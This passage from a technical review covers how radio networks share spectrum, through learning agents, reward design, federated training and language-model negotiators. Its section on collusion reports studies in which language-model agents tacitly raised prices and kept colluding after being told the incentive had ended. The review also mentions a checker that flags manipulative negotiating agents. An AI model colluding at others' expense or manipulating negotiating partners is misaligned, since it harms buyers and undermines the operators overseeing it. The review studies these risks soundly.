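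Over 500 runs of 60 slots, announcements raised total throughput by 4 to 12% of the maximum possible, with the largest gains when spectrum was scarce. The gains are larger relative to throughput without announcements. With 8 pairs, random choice should deliver about 80% of the maximum and the back-off rule about 85%. With 40 pairs, the expected figures are about 29% and 43%, so announcements should let the pairs deliver nearly 50% more data.

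The rule also leaves much of the information in the announcements unused. A pair that learns of a clash either transmits or stays silent, but never moves to an empty channel. If 40 pairs used the announcements to spread out over all 32 channels, they could reach 80% of the maximum. Even agreeing that the lower-numbered pair goes first would double the throughput of two clashing pairs, because the channel would never be idle or jammed.

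On the other hand, the comparison overstates how useful announcements would be to radios that can listen before they transmit. The pairs without announcements chose channels blindly, whereas the contest's networks could sense which channels were busy. The test also assumed that every announcement was true and that every pair obeyed the back-off rule. In a two-way clash, a pair that ignored the rule and always transmitted would get the channel half the time, twice as often as if it had followed the rule, while a neighbour that followed it would get nothing.

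## Can agents learn to share without sending messages?

Secondary users can learn from the results of their own transmissions when they lack a control channel like the contest's or share a band with radios that can't read their messages. If the receiver acknowledges the data, the channel was free; otherwise, another radio was probably using it.

In 2011, Venkatraman and Hamdaoui, in *Cooperative Q-Learning for Multiple Secondary Users in Dynamic Spectrum Access*, simulated six groups of secondary users choosing among three bands with capacities of 5, 10 and 15. Groups in the same band divided its capacity equally, so the ideal was one group in the first band, two in the second and three in the third, with 5 for each group. Every group kept an estimate Q of what each band was worth to it and corrected it after each use, with a simpler version of the rule in GatorWings' learners:

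Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the capacity the group received, and α is again the step size. A group usually chose the band with the highest estimate and occasionally picked one at random, in case its estimates were out of date.

Groups that learned alone spread out across the bands better than groups choosing at random, but they didn't reach the ideal balance. Groups did reach it when they told one another how likely they were to choose each band. Without these messages, the capacities that groups received varied about twice as much.

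Learning alone is hard because the other agents keep changing the environment each agent is learning about. Suppose one group has the band of capacity 10 to itself, and its estimate is 10. When a second group moves in, the first receives only 5. With α = 0.1, its estimate drops to 9.5, then 9.05, and so on toward 5. By the time the estimate is accurate, one of the groups may have left. The standard proof that this kind of learning finds the best choice assumes a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, so it doesn't cover several learners.

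Learners can also settle too early. *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (2026) describes two access points that can both transmit successfully at full power when they are 5 metres apart, but not at 4 metres. At 4 metres, a simple learner got stuck on a poor choice.

### What an agent observes and does

Later systems use neural networks but follow the same cycle. In the design by Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent goes through four steps in every time slot:

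1. Observe. The agent looks back over its last 15 slots to see which band it used, if any, and whether each transmission succeeded. It also has a clock that counts from 0 to 15 and starts again. It doesn't know how many other agents there are or what they did.
2. Act. It transmits in one band or stays silent. A neural network estimates the long-term value of each option, and the agent picks the highest, apart from a small share of random choices.
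3. Collect a reward. This is a number that the agent calculates from its own successes, collisions and silences.
4. Learn. The agent adjusts its neural network so that the estimates fit the rewards better.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents run this cycle at the same time. They affect one another only through collisions, so the designer influences how they treat one another mainly through the reward.

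### What selfish learners settle on

The simplest reward counts an agent's own successful transmissions. Naparstek and Cohen (2017), in *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access*, prove that this reward can lead to very inefficient outcomes when there are more users than channels. Suppose three users share two channels. Users 1 and 2 transmit on channel 1 in every slot, and user 3 does the same on channel 2. Users 1 and 2 get nothing through, but neither would gain by going silent or by switching to channel 2, where it would collide with user 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, although half the spectrum carries no data.

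Naparstek and Cohen's remedy is to have a central computer train one neural network for all users before the radio network starts operating. The training assumes that all users follow the same rules, so if one becomes more aggressive, they all do, and their rewards fall. Each user then runs its own copy, guided only by its own acknowledgements. In simulated groups of 3 to 11 users, who didn't know the size of their group, the channel delivered data almost 80% of the time, compared with 39 to 44% for users who transmit at random with the best possible probability.

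Independent learners can avoid endless collisions if each collision costs them something, but one agent may then take everything. Zhang and colleagues tested a common reward of 3 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for silence. When ten agents shared one band, a single agent took it permanently and the other nine fell silent. The band carried data in every slot, but fairness was only 0.10 on Jain's index:

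J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the throughput of agent i, and n is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all agents get the same throughput and 1/n when one agent gets all of it.

How well stations share a channel also depends on how they learn. *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (Szczech, Wojnar et al., 2026) compares several bandit algorithms, which are simple learners that estimate the value of each option without looking at recent history. Every station earned 1 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for silence. With one algorithm, a single station took the channel, and throughput came close to 100%. With another, called softmax, all stations transmitted with nearly the same probability and Jain's fairness index stayed above 0.93, but throughput was only about 37%, the limit when many equal stations transmit at random.

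Stations that are each rewarded only for their own success can end up sharing the channel or leaving it to one station. If ten stations each transmit 7.4% of the time, a transmission succeeds half the time, so transmitting and staying silent are worth the same on average and no station gains by changing. They also gain nothing by changing if one station transmits constantly and the other nine stay silent.

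### Writing fairness into the reward

An obvious remedy for selfishness is to reward every agent for the group's total, but this can be less fair than a selfish reward. Naparstek and Cohen trained their users with three different rewards and tested 100 users on 50 channels:

| Each user's reward | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Its own successes | Unequal shares, but nobody gets zero |
| Everybody's successes, added up | Some users transmit all the time and the rest never do |
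| The sum of the logarithms of everybody's successes | Nearly equal shares |

The total number of successful transmissions is the same whoever transmits, so rewarding agents for it gives them no reason to let a silent user in. Rewarding the logarithm of each user's successes favours users that have had few, as it does in Cao and Zheng's bargaining groups. Naparstek and Cohen approximate the logarithm by counting a user's first success as 1, its second as ½ and its tenth as ⅒, and they give every user the sum as its reward.

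*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) describes a similar problem among Wi-Fi access points. Even a shared reward designed for fairness starved the access point that suffered the most interference, because the others kept earning rewards without it. Adding an individual reward for each access point gave it some chances to transmit.

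Zhang and colleagues build fairness into a reward that an agent can calculate without any information about the others. For a single band, it is

success: 0.096 × (1 − w)

collision: −1.06 × w

silence: 0.0516, or −0.06 if the agent has been silent for the last 16 slots

Here w measures how much the agent has used the band lately. A transmission in the previous slot adds about ½, one in the slot before that adds ¼, and so on. An agent that has just transmitted would therefore earn at most 0.048 by succeeding again in the next slot, less than the 0.0516 it earns by staying silent. After one silent slot, a success can earn 0.072, so transmitting becomes the better choice.

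With ten agents on one band, this reward raised fairness from 0.10 to 0.91, and the band still carried data in 97% of slots. Across twelve combinations of agents and bands, average fairness rose from 0.46 to 0.85, while throughput fell by about 3%. With nine agents on two bands, fairness reached only 0.63. Zhang and colleagues tuned the numbers in the reward by hand and ran each experiment only once.

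The clock matters almost as much as the reward. Without it, the ten agents used only 41% of the slots and fairness dropped to 0.48. Two agents with the same clock can settle into alternating, with one using the even slots and the other the odd ones. A common clock thus provides some of the coordination that agents would otherwise get from messages, but someone has to supply the clock.

Agents can also learn from collisions. In Musical Chairs, a method from *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015), players first choose channels at random to estimate how good each channel is and, from the rate of collisions, how many players there are. Each then tries the best channels at random and keeps the first one where it doesn't collide. Players can even collide deliberately to send coded signals, but *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) reports that the loss from this signalling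 grows with the number of players and channels, which can be large in real radio networks.

### Radars that reserve their frequencies

A more realistic test involves radars, which need wide bands and spend most of their time listening for echoes. Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, simulate several radars that share a 100 MHz band as secondary users without communicating. Recorded or simulated signals represent the primary users.

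Each radar sends a pulse lasting about 10 microseconds and then listens for 19 times as long. Before each pulse, it chooses a centre frequency and a bandwidth. It can see which parts of the band have recently been busy, but it can't tell who was using them. Its reward for each pulse is

R = R_active + Σ R_passive − R_adapt

R_active = B − 30.3 C

R_passive = −30.3 C / 30

R_adapt = ½ |B − B̄| + ½ |f − f̄|

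B is the bandwidth that the radar transmits without a collision, C is the bandwidth that collides, and f is the centre frequency. The bars mark averages over the current group of 256 pulses. A radar combines these pulses to measure how fast a target is moving, and changing frequency or bandwidth within the group distorts the measurement.

Colliding on one megahertz during a pulse cancels the reward for about 30 MHz of clean transmission. The passive term applies to each of the 19 snapshots in which the radar only listens, so staying on a frequency that others are using can lower the reward by up to another 19 per megahertz. This pushes radars away from frequencies where others would drown out their echoes.

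The most unusual part of the reward is that the frequencies a radar uses for a pulse stay reserved for it until its next pulse. Another radar that transmits on them in the meantime receives the full collision penalty, even though the two pulses never overlap. The radar that was there first isn't penalized, so the later one has to move.

Elliott and colleagues' own learner adapts model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), in which an agent takes into account how its actions affect what the others learn. In their version, a genetic algorithm adjusts five settings, such as the learning rate and how widely the radar explores, and keeps those that earn the most reward. It does not model the other radars, so any shaping of their behaviour is indirect.

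Each test used three radars in one of five environments. Four were recordings, from two frequency ranges in each of two campus buildings, and the fifth was a simulation. The sense-and-avoid radar follows a fixed rule of taking the widest gap in the latest snapshot. PPO and DQN are standard learning methods. The numbers are the average bandwidth in collision, in megahertz, when all three radars used the same method.

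| Environment | Sense-and-avoid | PPO | DQN | Trio with the highest reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar centre, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 40.7 | 13.9 | 3.2 | M-FOS |
| Radar centre, 2.59–2.69 GHz | 32.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 | M-FOS |
| Simulated signals | 45.1 | 11.4 | 3.0 | M-FOS without the genetic algorithm |
| Memorial Union, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 14.9 | 1.6 | 4.2 | One each of PPO, DQN and M-FOS |
| Memorial Union, 2.59–2.69 GHz | 35.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | One each of PPO, DQN and M-FOS |

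When a radar was alone, sense-and-avoid earned the highest reward in all five environments, with less than 1 MHz in collision. It failed when other radars were present, because a reserved frequency looks empty between pulses. The learning agents had been penalized often enough to avoid these gaps.

M-FOS trios kept collisions low, at 2.0 MHz in the first environment and 0.4 MHz in the simulation, partly by using little bandwidth. In the simulation, every radar transmitted over 10 MHz, the narrowest bandwidth allowed, so the three left 70% of the band to others.

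The reported rewards are harder to compare. In the first environment, the mixed trio collided less than the M-FOS trio and used more bandwidth, yet its reported reward is eleven times worse, which the reward formula could hardly produce. The figures would be consistent if some rewards were averaged over all 20 snapshots between pulses and others were not. In that case, the mixed trio did best there too, which would strengthen the case that different learners can share a band and weaken the case for M-FOS.

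These results fall short of a working system in two ways. A collision of 2 MHz for every 10 MHz transmitted would be far too much if it affected a primary user, and the figures don't show which users were affected. The reward is also calculated from the simulator's record of which radar has reserved which frequencies. A radar in the field can detect only that a frequency is busy, so it couldn't calculate the reward exactly and would have to rely on what it had learned beforehand.

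### Learning to reuse a channel

A good sharing policy should also discover which radios are far enough apart to reuse a channel. Shea and Wong tested this in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, using the Colosseum emulator after the DARPA contest. In the scenario, Alleys of Austin, five squads of soldiers move through a neighbourhood, each with a network of ten radios. The five networks share 20 channels of 1 MHz. Traffic grows over three two-minute stages, from phone calls to video and large files.

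In this experiment, as in the contest, the networks did send one another messages, which gave their positions, frequencies and scores. Each network's agent received 28 numbers, including every rival's score, bandwidth and distance, and chose how many channels to use, from 0 to 20. Fixed rules then picked the channels, and two networks could use the same one if they were at least about 290 metres apart. The rules also decided which traffic to carry.

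Shea and Wong set the contest's threshold at the highest possible score, so every network always received the score of the weakest. They trained the agents on eight runs and tested them on five more, against networks that always took four channels each:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four channels for each network | 11,313 |
| Deep Q-learning | 16,751 |
| One network alone with all 20 channels | 26,058 |

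The learners scored 48% higher by reusing spectrum. Each of the five networks usually requested five channels, for a total of 25 when only 20 were available. In the final stage of one run, networks 1, 2 and 3 settled on separate sets of five channels, and networks 0 and 4 were far enough apart to share the remaining five.

However, the agents learned only how many channels to ask for, and they usually asked for five. Shea and Wong didn't test networks that always took five, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required learning. All five networks also had the same design and traffic, and the agents competed in the same scenario they trained in.

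### Training together, deciding alone

Central training works well, but it normally requires every network to hand over its measurements. *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination* (Baziza Paz, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents FASCIA, a method in which networks share what they have learned instead. One agent manages each network of up to 15 users and picks one of ten channels for it. The channels overlap, so networks on neighbouring channels can also interfere with each other.

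The agent observes the share of its users whose SINR is high enough on each channel, and it knows which channel it is on. If at least 90% of its users have a high enough SINR on the channel it picks, its reward is 4. Otherwise, its reward is between −1 and 1, depending on how that channel ranks among the ten. Any positive reward rises by 10% if the agent stays on the same channel.

Training consists of 1,000 rounds, and each round has four steps:

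1. A server sends the same neural network to all agents.
2. Each agent makes 20 channel decisions and stores the results in its own memory.
3. Each agent adjusts its copy of the network ten times, using only its own memory.
4. The agents send their adjusted copies back, and the server averages them.

Agents with different neighbours learn different things, and their copies can drift so far apart that the average is poor. One version of FASCIA therefore adds a penalty to each agent's training objective:

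(μ/2) ‖w − wᵗ‖²

Here w stands for the agent's current parameters, wᵗ for the parameters the server sent out, and μ is 0.01. The penalty grows as a copy moves further from the common starting point.

The network has about 36,000 parameters, so one copy takes up about 145 kilobytes if each parameter uses four bytes. An agent that took part in every training round would upload about 145 megabytes, and the agents exchange nothing after training.

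Baziza Paz and colleagues compared FASCIA with a benchmark that pools all the agents' experience during training. Their quality score is the average of the mean share of satisfied users across all networks and the share in the worst-off network.

| Method | 2 to 7 networks (as in training) | 8 to 15 networks (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| FASCIA with the penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 |
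| FASCIA without the penalty | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fixed rule: move to an adjacent channel if it is clearly better | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Random channel, never changed | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Keeping the experience local lowers the score by about 0.01 to 0.02, and the penalty against drifting makes hardly any difference. The gap between FASCIA and the fixed rule is small in sparse networks but large in crowded ones. With 15 networks, FASCIA scored about 0.70 and the fixed rule 0.47.

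Every FASCIA agent is selfish in that its reward ignores the other networks, but the design gives it few ways to act selfishly. It can't raise its power or take a second channel. Once 90% of its users are satisfied, it earns 4.4 for staying on its channel and 4 for moving to a cleaner one, so it has no reason to move and disturb another network. All the agents also run the same neural network. As with Zhang and colleagues' reward for silence and the radars' reserved frequencies, the designer has removed most of the conflict before learning starts, so the agents only have to learn how to avoid one another.

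Rival operators might not accept such a design. If an operator changed its agent's reward to favour throughput, the agent would no longer stop at 90%. Operators would also have to trust the server and one another's uploads. The simulation draws a new layout of networks for every round, whereas real networks mostly stay in place, which would give far less variety.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can come to rely on one another's habits. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the ability to work with partners an agent has never met zero-shot coordination, and describes two main ways to achieve it. One is to exploit symmetries that the designer knows about in the task, and the other is to train with partners that are as varied as possible. FASCIA's test with more networks doesn't measure this ability because every newcomer runs the same neural network.

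In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning With Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Multi Access*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train an agent to share a channel with users whose protocols it does not know, such as a fixed schedule or random access. The agent trains in many environments with different users so that it can quickly recognise a new environment. In simulations, it did slightly worse than specialised learners in the environments it had trained in, but it adapted faster and performed better in new ones.

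The agent is again rewarded for cooperating. In the version that puts the most weight on fairness, the agent's reward for its own success equals the neighbours' share of recent successes, and its reward for a neighbour's success equals its own share. If the agent has had 70% of recent successes, it receives 0.3 for its next success and 0.7 for a neighbour's, so it gains more by holding back. The two rewards are equal when the agent has had half of recent successes. However, the agent counts all its neighbours as one because it can't tell them apart. With four neighbours, this balance would give the agent 50% of the successes and each neighbour only 12.5% on average.

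The neighbours in that study follow fixed rules, so they are easier to learn than agents that are also learning, or than the contest's rivals, whose software kept changing. Elliott and colleagues trained radars alone and then put them together. The PPO radars started with far better rewards than untrained ones, but they still needed about 110,000 groups of pulses to settle, compared with 300,000 without the earlier training. At 52 milliseconds a group, 110,000 groups take more than an hour and a half, during which the radars would be causing collisions. Yang, Cao and colleagues' access points, which exchange messages, settled in seconds.

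Partners may also be deliberately selfish. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (2020) gives methods that still work when one player ignores the common rules for its own gain, provided that each channel is equally good for every player. If channel quality differs between players, as it usually does for radios in different places, no method can guarantee both resistance to a selfish player and an average loss that shrinks towards zero over time.

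## Can language-model agents negotiate over spectrum?

A learning agent's goal is a reward formula, so an operator must write a new formula and retrain the agent to change that goal. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can take a goal in plain words and give reasons for the terms it accepts. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to negotiate in mobile networks. In most of their experiments, conventional software calculates the numbers, and the negotiating parties all share one operator's network.

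### The model talks, other software calculates

These systems divide the work in much the same way. A language model represents an operator, a tenant (a company that rents capacity on an operator's network) or a slice (the part of a network's capacity set aside for one kind of service). It reads its owner's instructions and the other agents' messages, then proposes or accepts terms. A numerical optimiser works out which terms are feasible, and a checker rejects proposals that break a limit. A fast controller then carries out the agreement.

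Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, tested what happens without the optimiser. Tenants who wanted anything from 0 to 100 Mbit/s had to agree on one throughput figure, with the operator's agent as mediator. In the assisted version, an optimiser scored each figure x for tenant i as

−αᵢ (x − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the tenant's demand and αᵢ is how much it minds missing it. The optimiser added the mediator's own preferences and solved the problem 100 times with slightly altered demands. It then gave every agent the 95% confidence interval for the average answer, a much narrower range than the one the 100 answers covered. An agent could bid outside the range only if it explained why. The table shows how far the negotiators ended up from the best figure, in Mbit/s.

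| Language model | On its own | With the optimiser's range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18.5 | 1.3 |

A well-tuned optimiser without a language model missed by 0.9 Mbit/s, and a badly tuned one by 22 Mbit/s. An agent given the range already has most of the answer, so the improvement shows that the models can follow a numerical hint but doesn't show that they bargain well. GPT-4o did 0.3 Mbit/s better than the well-tuned optimiser and took ten seconds.

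Current models are much stronger than these and would probably make smaller errors, but there would still be little reason to let one compute interference. The SINR at each receiver depends on every transmitter's power and gain. An ordinary program can calculate it almost instantly and get the same result every time, and the other side can repeat the calculation. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management*, also warn that general-purpose models often give spectrum advice that sounds plausible but is technically wrong.

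An optimiser doesn't make the agents honest, though. If two equally weighted tenants ask for 10 and 90 Mbit/s with no mediator, the formula gives 50. If the second tenant asks for 100 instead, the formula gives 55, which is closer to what that tenant really wants.

### Three tenants on one network

The most complete test so far is *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), which ran on a real 5G cell with 40 MHz of spectrum and a peak rate of 133.7 Mbit/s. It had three tenants. Media-Flex streamed video to an airport lounge, Factory-Ops controlled robots that needed short delays, and IoT-Sense ran cheap city sensors. Each had a language-model agent, and a fourth agent mediated for the operator, which wanted to save energy. A negotiation has four steps:

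1. Each tenant states its goal in ordinary language, along with limits on throughput, delay and cost.
2. An optimiser searches for divisions of bandwidth, computing, power and storage among the three slices. It starts with 60 candidates, varies and recombines them for 80 generations, and discards those that break a limit. It keeps the Pareto efficient ones, judged by total throughput, delay, cost and energy, and offers the agents three of them.
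3. Each agent picks an offer and explains its choice, and the mediator recommends one.
4. When all the agents accept the same offer, the network's controller applies it.

The experiment had four phases, and the agents agreed after one exchange of messages in each. The table gives the agreed throughput and delay.

| Phase | Media-Flex | Factory-Ops | IoT-Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal | 60 Mbit/s, 5.7 ms | 35 Mbit/s, 1.5 ms | 38 Mbit/s, 5.5 ms |
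| Weak signal | 11 Mbit/s, 8.8 ms | 7 Mbit/s, 3.4 ms | 7 Mbit/s, 7.5 ms |
| Planned shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good signal, first two tenants swap needs | 38 Mbit/s, 1.5 ms | 58 Mbit/s, 5.7 ms | 38 Mbit/s, 5.5 ms |

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues compared this with a fixed agreement. After the swap, Factory-Ops got 58 Mbit/s instead of 35, a gain of 66%, although the paper's abstract gives 37%. Media-Flex's median delay fell by 73%, from 5.7 to 1.5 ms. Over the whole experiment, Factory-Ops used 8.3% fewer resource blocks, the small units of time and frequency that a 5G cell allocates.

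These gains come from updating the agreement, and the experiment doesn't show that they required negotiation, since a timer and a rerun of the optimiser might have done as well. Total throughput was about 133 Mbit/s before the swap and 134 after it, so Factory-Ops gained roughly what Media-Flex gave up. The saving in resource blocks combines a 24% reduction when demand was low with a 16% increase when it was high. If the four phases were equally long, switching the slice off for one would save 25%, and giving it 66% more resource blocks in the last would add about 16%.

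Agreement was also easy to reach because the offers were nearly identical. In the first phase, all three offers gave the same total throughput and delay. Media-Flex would have gained 0.7 Mbit/s if the agents had chosen its best offer, and IoT-Sense would have saved 55 cents with its own best offer. Energy use varied more, from 22.8 to 28.2 watts, and the agents chose the offer that used the least. The third offer was worse than the other two on total cost and energy and no better on the other totals, so it wasn't Pareto efficient by the optimiser's own measures.

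### What the checker catches

Agoran checks proposals in several ways, including with an agent that looks up regulations. On 50 questions from US spectrum manuals, a small language model answered 8% correctly from memory and 100% when software first found the relevant passages for it.

A second agent looks for hostile or manipulative messages. It caught 230 of 270 of these messages when the others came from agents that were only disagreeable, and it wrongly flagged 12 of 180 harmless ones. Warnings brought hostile agents about 20% closer to the group's position. An agent that politely overstates its needs would be harder to detect.

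Finally, a fixed formula gives each agent a trust score:

T = 0.15 S + 0.85 C

C measures how accurate and coherent the agent's explanation is. S starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 if the agent picks an offer that isn't on the list, by up to 1/3 if the offer doesn't suit its stated goal, and by 1/3 if it disagrees with the mediator. Proposing an impossible division therefore lowers an agent's score by only 0.05 points, the same as disagreeing with the mediator. Independent networks would be unlikely to accept a mediator whose opinion counts as much as whether an offer is possible.

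A small model with one billion parameters, which the researchers had tuned on 100 negotiations by GPT-4.1, reached 78% of GPT-4.1's score when another language model rated the dialogues. But its trust score was the lowest of the eight models tested, at 2.05 out of 5, mainly because its explanations were unreliable.

### Bargains between separate operators

Agoran divides one operator's resources among its tenants, which is easier than negotiating a division between independent secondary networks. The tenants' slices share a cell that gives each slice its own resource blocks, so the optimiser's throughput formula has no term for interference between them. The operator knows the state of the whole network, enforces the result and can impose a division if negotiation fails. Independent networks would have to measure how much they interfere with each other, trust each other's measurements and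 have a reason to keep the agreement.

In *BLAST*, Abognah and Basir (2026) come closer to that case by simulating a market in which one operator sold 25 blocks of 10 MHz to three others. Each operator's agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked in three stages, analysing past trades, planning a bid and checking that it had the money or spectrum to carry out the bid. A shared ledger recorded who owned each block and kept bids secret until the auction closed.

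Abognah and Basir compared these agents with simple programs that followed fixed bidding rules. The programs bid about two thirds of a block's value to them in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, and the full value in a second-price auction. The table shows the total gain from trade, which is the combined profits of buyers and sellers in dollars.

| Buyers' values | Selling method | Language-model agents | Fixed rules |
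|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Posted price | 2,775 | 2,800 |
| Different | First-price auction | 2,600 | 2,775 |
| Different | Second-price auction | 3,050 | 2,550 |
| Equal | Posted price | 4,050 | 3,975 |
| Equal | First-price auction | 3,525 | 3,975 |
| Equal | Second-price auction | 4,050 | 4,275 |

The language-model agents did better than the fixed-rule agents in only two of the six markets. Their largest lead, $500, was in the second-price auction with different values. Bidding the full value is already the best strategy there, so the lead probably doesn't come from cleverer bidding. The fixed-rule agents completed 22 transactions in that market and may have left some blocks unsold.

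Abognah and Basir also report efficiency as a percentage of the best possible result, but that benchmark ranges from $4,700 to $5,700 when, by their own definition, it should be the same in every market, so dollar totals are safer to compare. The market also had no radios. Each block gave its owner exclusive use of a frequency, so the agents never had to negotiate over interference.

### Biased negotiators

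People who bargain tend to stay close to the first number mentioned, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, studied a version in which an agent sticks to its own opening offer. Two agents had at most five rounds to agree on how to divide 60 MHz of spectrum and some computing power between a video slice and a slice that needs very short delays. Both ran on a one-billion-parameter language model, and each predicted its delays with a private simulation of the network.

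The researchers describe an anchored agent as one that maximises

U(a) − γ d(a, a₀)

where U is the value of an allocation a, d is its distance from the opening offer a₀, and γ is the strength of the bias. Suppose a slice does best with 20 MHz, loses value with the square of the difference and opens at 30 MHz. If d is also a squared distance and γ is 1, the agent settles at 25 MHz and wastes 5.

Their remedy is to draw the opening offer at random, usually from slightly below what the slice needs. The offer ranges from 60% to 110% of the need for the video slice, most often near 90%, and from 85% to 110% for the other slice. Over 200 simulated negotiations, this saved up to 25% of the energy, relative to the network's maximum consumption, and both slices stayed within their delay limits. However, the agents in the comparison group opened with a safety margin of about 5% above the need, so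 some of the saving may come from asking for less rather than from randomness. The program also chooses the random offer and instructs the language model to use it, so the model doesn't decide its own opening offer.

Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, studied agents that ignore rare but severe delays. Suppose 99 packets take 4 ms each and one takes 100 ms. The average is about 5 ms, within a 10 ms limit, even though one packet took ten times that long. In 200 simulated negotiations, agents that judged offers by average delay broke the 10 ms limit 11 times. Agents that judged them by the average of the worst cases never broke it, but they saved about 2 to 15% of the energy, compared with 26 to 30% for the agents that used average delay.

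Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, far above the slice's target of 0.001%. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether language models are prone to this error, because the researchers programmed one group of agents to use the average. In both studies, how well the agents negotiate depends most on the numerical software around the model.

### Agreeing at other people's expense

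Agents that are good at reaching agreements could collude, for example by keeping the price of spectrum high. None of the spectrum experiments above tested for this, but researchers have seen it in simulated markets for other goods. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% without an explicit agreement. Groups of three raised them by 36%, groups of four by 11% and groups of five by 3%. Collusion broke down completely when the language models faced Q-learning agents, because the two kinds of agent couldn't interpret each other's signals.

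That is reassuring for buyers, but for the same reason, secondary users that want to cooperate could fail to recognise each other's cooperative moves if their agents were designed independently.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents kept colluding after the reward that had caused the collusion ended, even when the researchers told them it had ended. The collusion also persisted in the remaining agent when its partner was replaced. Wiping the agents' memory ended it, but in a shared band this would also stop agents from punishing a neighbour that had broken a sharing agreement, because they would forget past rounds.

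### Robots that measure the spectrum

Negotiators need to know how strongly their networks interfere with each other, and mobile robots could measure this. Diao and colleagues describe a prototype at a flight base in Nanjing that combines fixed monitoring stations with ground vehicles and drones. The stations listen continuously, and a central system sends out vehicles or drones when it detects a signal it can't locate. In a test in a built-up area, the machines mapped signal strength in three dimensions. A statistical model estimated the strength and the uncertainty at every point, and these estimates guided where the machines measured next.

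The test produced a map but no figures for its accuracy, and the machines didn't negotiate over spectrum. Diao and colleagues list coordination among many agents with incomplete information as an unsolved problem.

### Which decisions can wait for an answer?

Among buildings, a radio signal can change from strong to weak when the receiver moves about half a wavelength, which is 4.3 cm at 3.5 GHz. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.5 ms, and a pedestrian in about 30 ms. Language models are much slower:

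| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| One short answer from a model with three billion parameters (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein) | 0.08 seconds |
| One answer in the studies of anchoring and rare delays | 0.95 to 1.4 seconds |
| A complete Agoran negotiation | 1.3 to 5.6 seconds |
| A negotiation over a single throughput figure, in several rounds (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein) | 9 to 48 seconds |

Agents that answer quickly can still take a long time to agree. Two agents that take turns for five rounds give ten answers, which take about 10 seconds at 0.95 seconds each. By comparison, one bargain between Wi-Fi access points in FLEX, the system by Yang, Cao and colleagues, takes about 12 milliseconds.

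Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein therefore leave moment-to-moment decisions to a simple controller, which adjusts a slice's share of the resource blocks:

new share = K × (target throughput − current throughput) + current share

The controller computes this in about a microsecond. A language model runs only when the controller needs more than two attempts on average to reach its target, and it changes only K, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. In tests with recorded signals from 78 vehicle journeys and a target of 20 Mbit/s, the combination missed the target by 4.4 Mbit/s with the three-billion-parameter model. A hand-tuned controller missed by 4.5 Mbit/s, and GPT-4o without a controller missed by 12.8 Mbit/s. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) likewise assigns narrow, fast control loops to reinforcement learning and open-ended reasoning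 to language models.

Language-model agents are too slow to choose the power or time slot of each transmission, or to find a gap between radar pulses. They are fast enough to divide a band for the next hour, set the price of a lease or decide how much spectrum a busy network may borrow. When a primary user returns to a channel, a secondary user can't wait several seconds for its agent to choose a new one. But the agents can agree beforehand which channel each network will move to, so that a controller can switch immediately.

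## What makes cooperation fail among agents that want to cooperate?

Agents that are honest and keep their promises can still interfere with one another. They may have no way to communicate, misjudge who interferes with whom, or keep to an agreement after the conditions it was based on have changed. Other radios in the band may not understand their messages, and in a crowded area the messages can take up more time than the agents can spare.

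### Agents that can't find one another

Two agents can't negotiate over the air until both are on the same channel at the same time, and the difficulty of getting there is called the rendezvous problem. Suppose agent A can use channels 1, 2 and 3 and agent B can use 2, 3 and 4, because they are near different primary users. Neither knows the other's list, and they have no control channel. If each agent jumps to a random channel on its own list in every time slot, they have a 2 in 9 chance of meeting in each slot, so finding each other takes 4.5 slots on average. With 60 channels each, 40 of them in common, it takes 90 slots on average.

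A shared rule shortens the search, as Liu, Cheng and Chang (2025) explain in *Consistent Channel Hopping Algorithms for the Multichannel Rendezvous Problem*. In every slot, all agents shuffle the full list of channels in the same way, using the same pseudo-random program, and each goes to the first channel in the shuffled order that it can use. If the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, both agents go to channel 3 and meet. If it is 1, 3, 2, 4, A goes to 1 and B goes to 3. They meet whenever the first channel that either of them can use is one that both can use, so the average search time in slots is

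(channels that at least one of them can use) / (channels that both can use)

This gives 4/2 = 2 slots in the small example and 80/40 = 2 slots in the large one.

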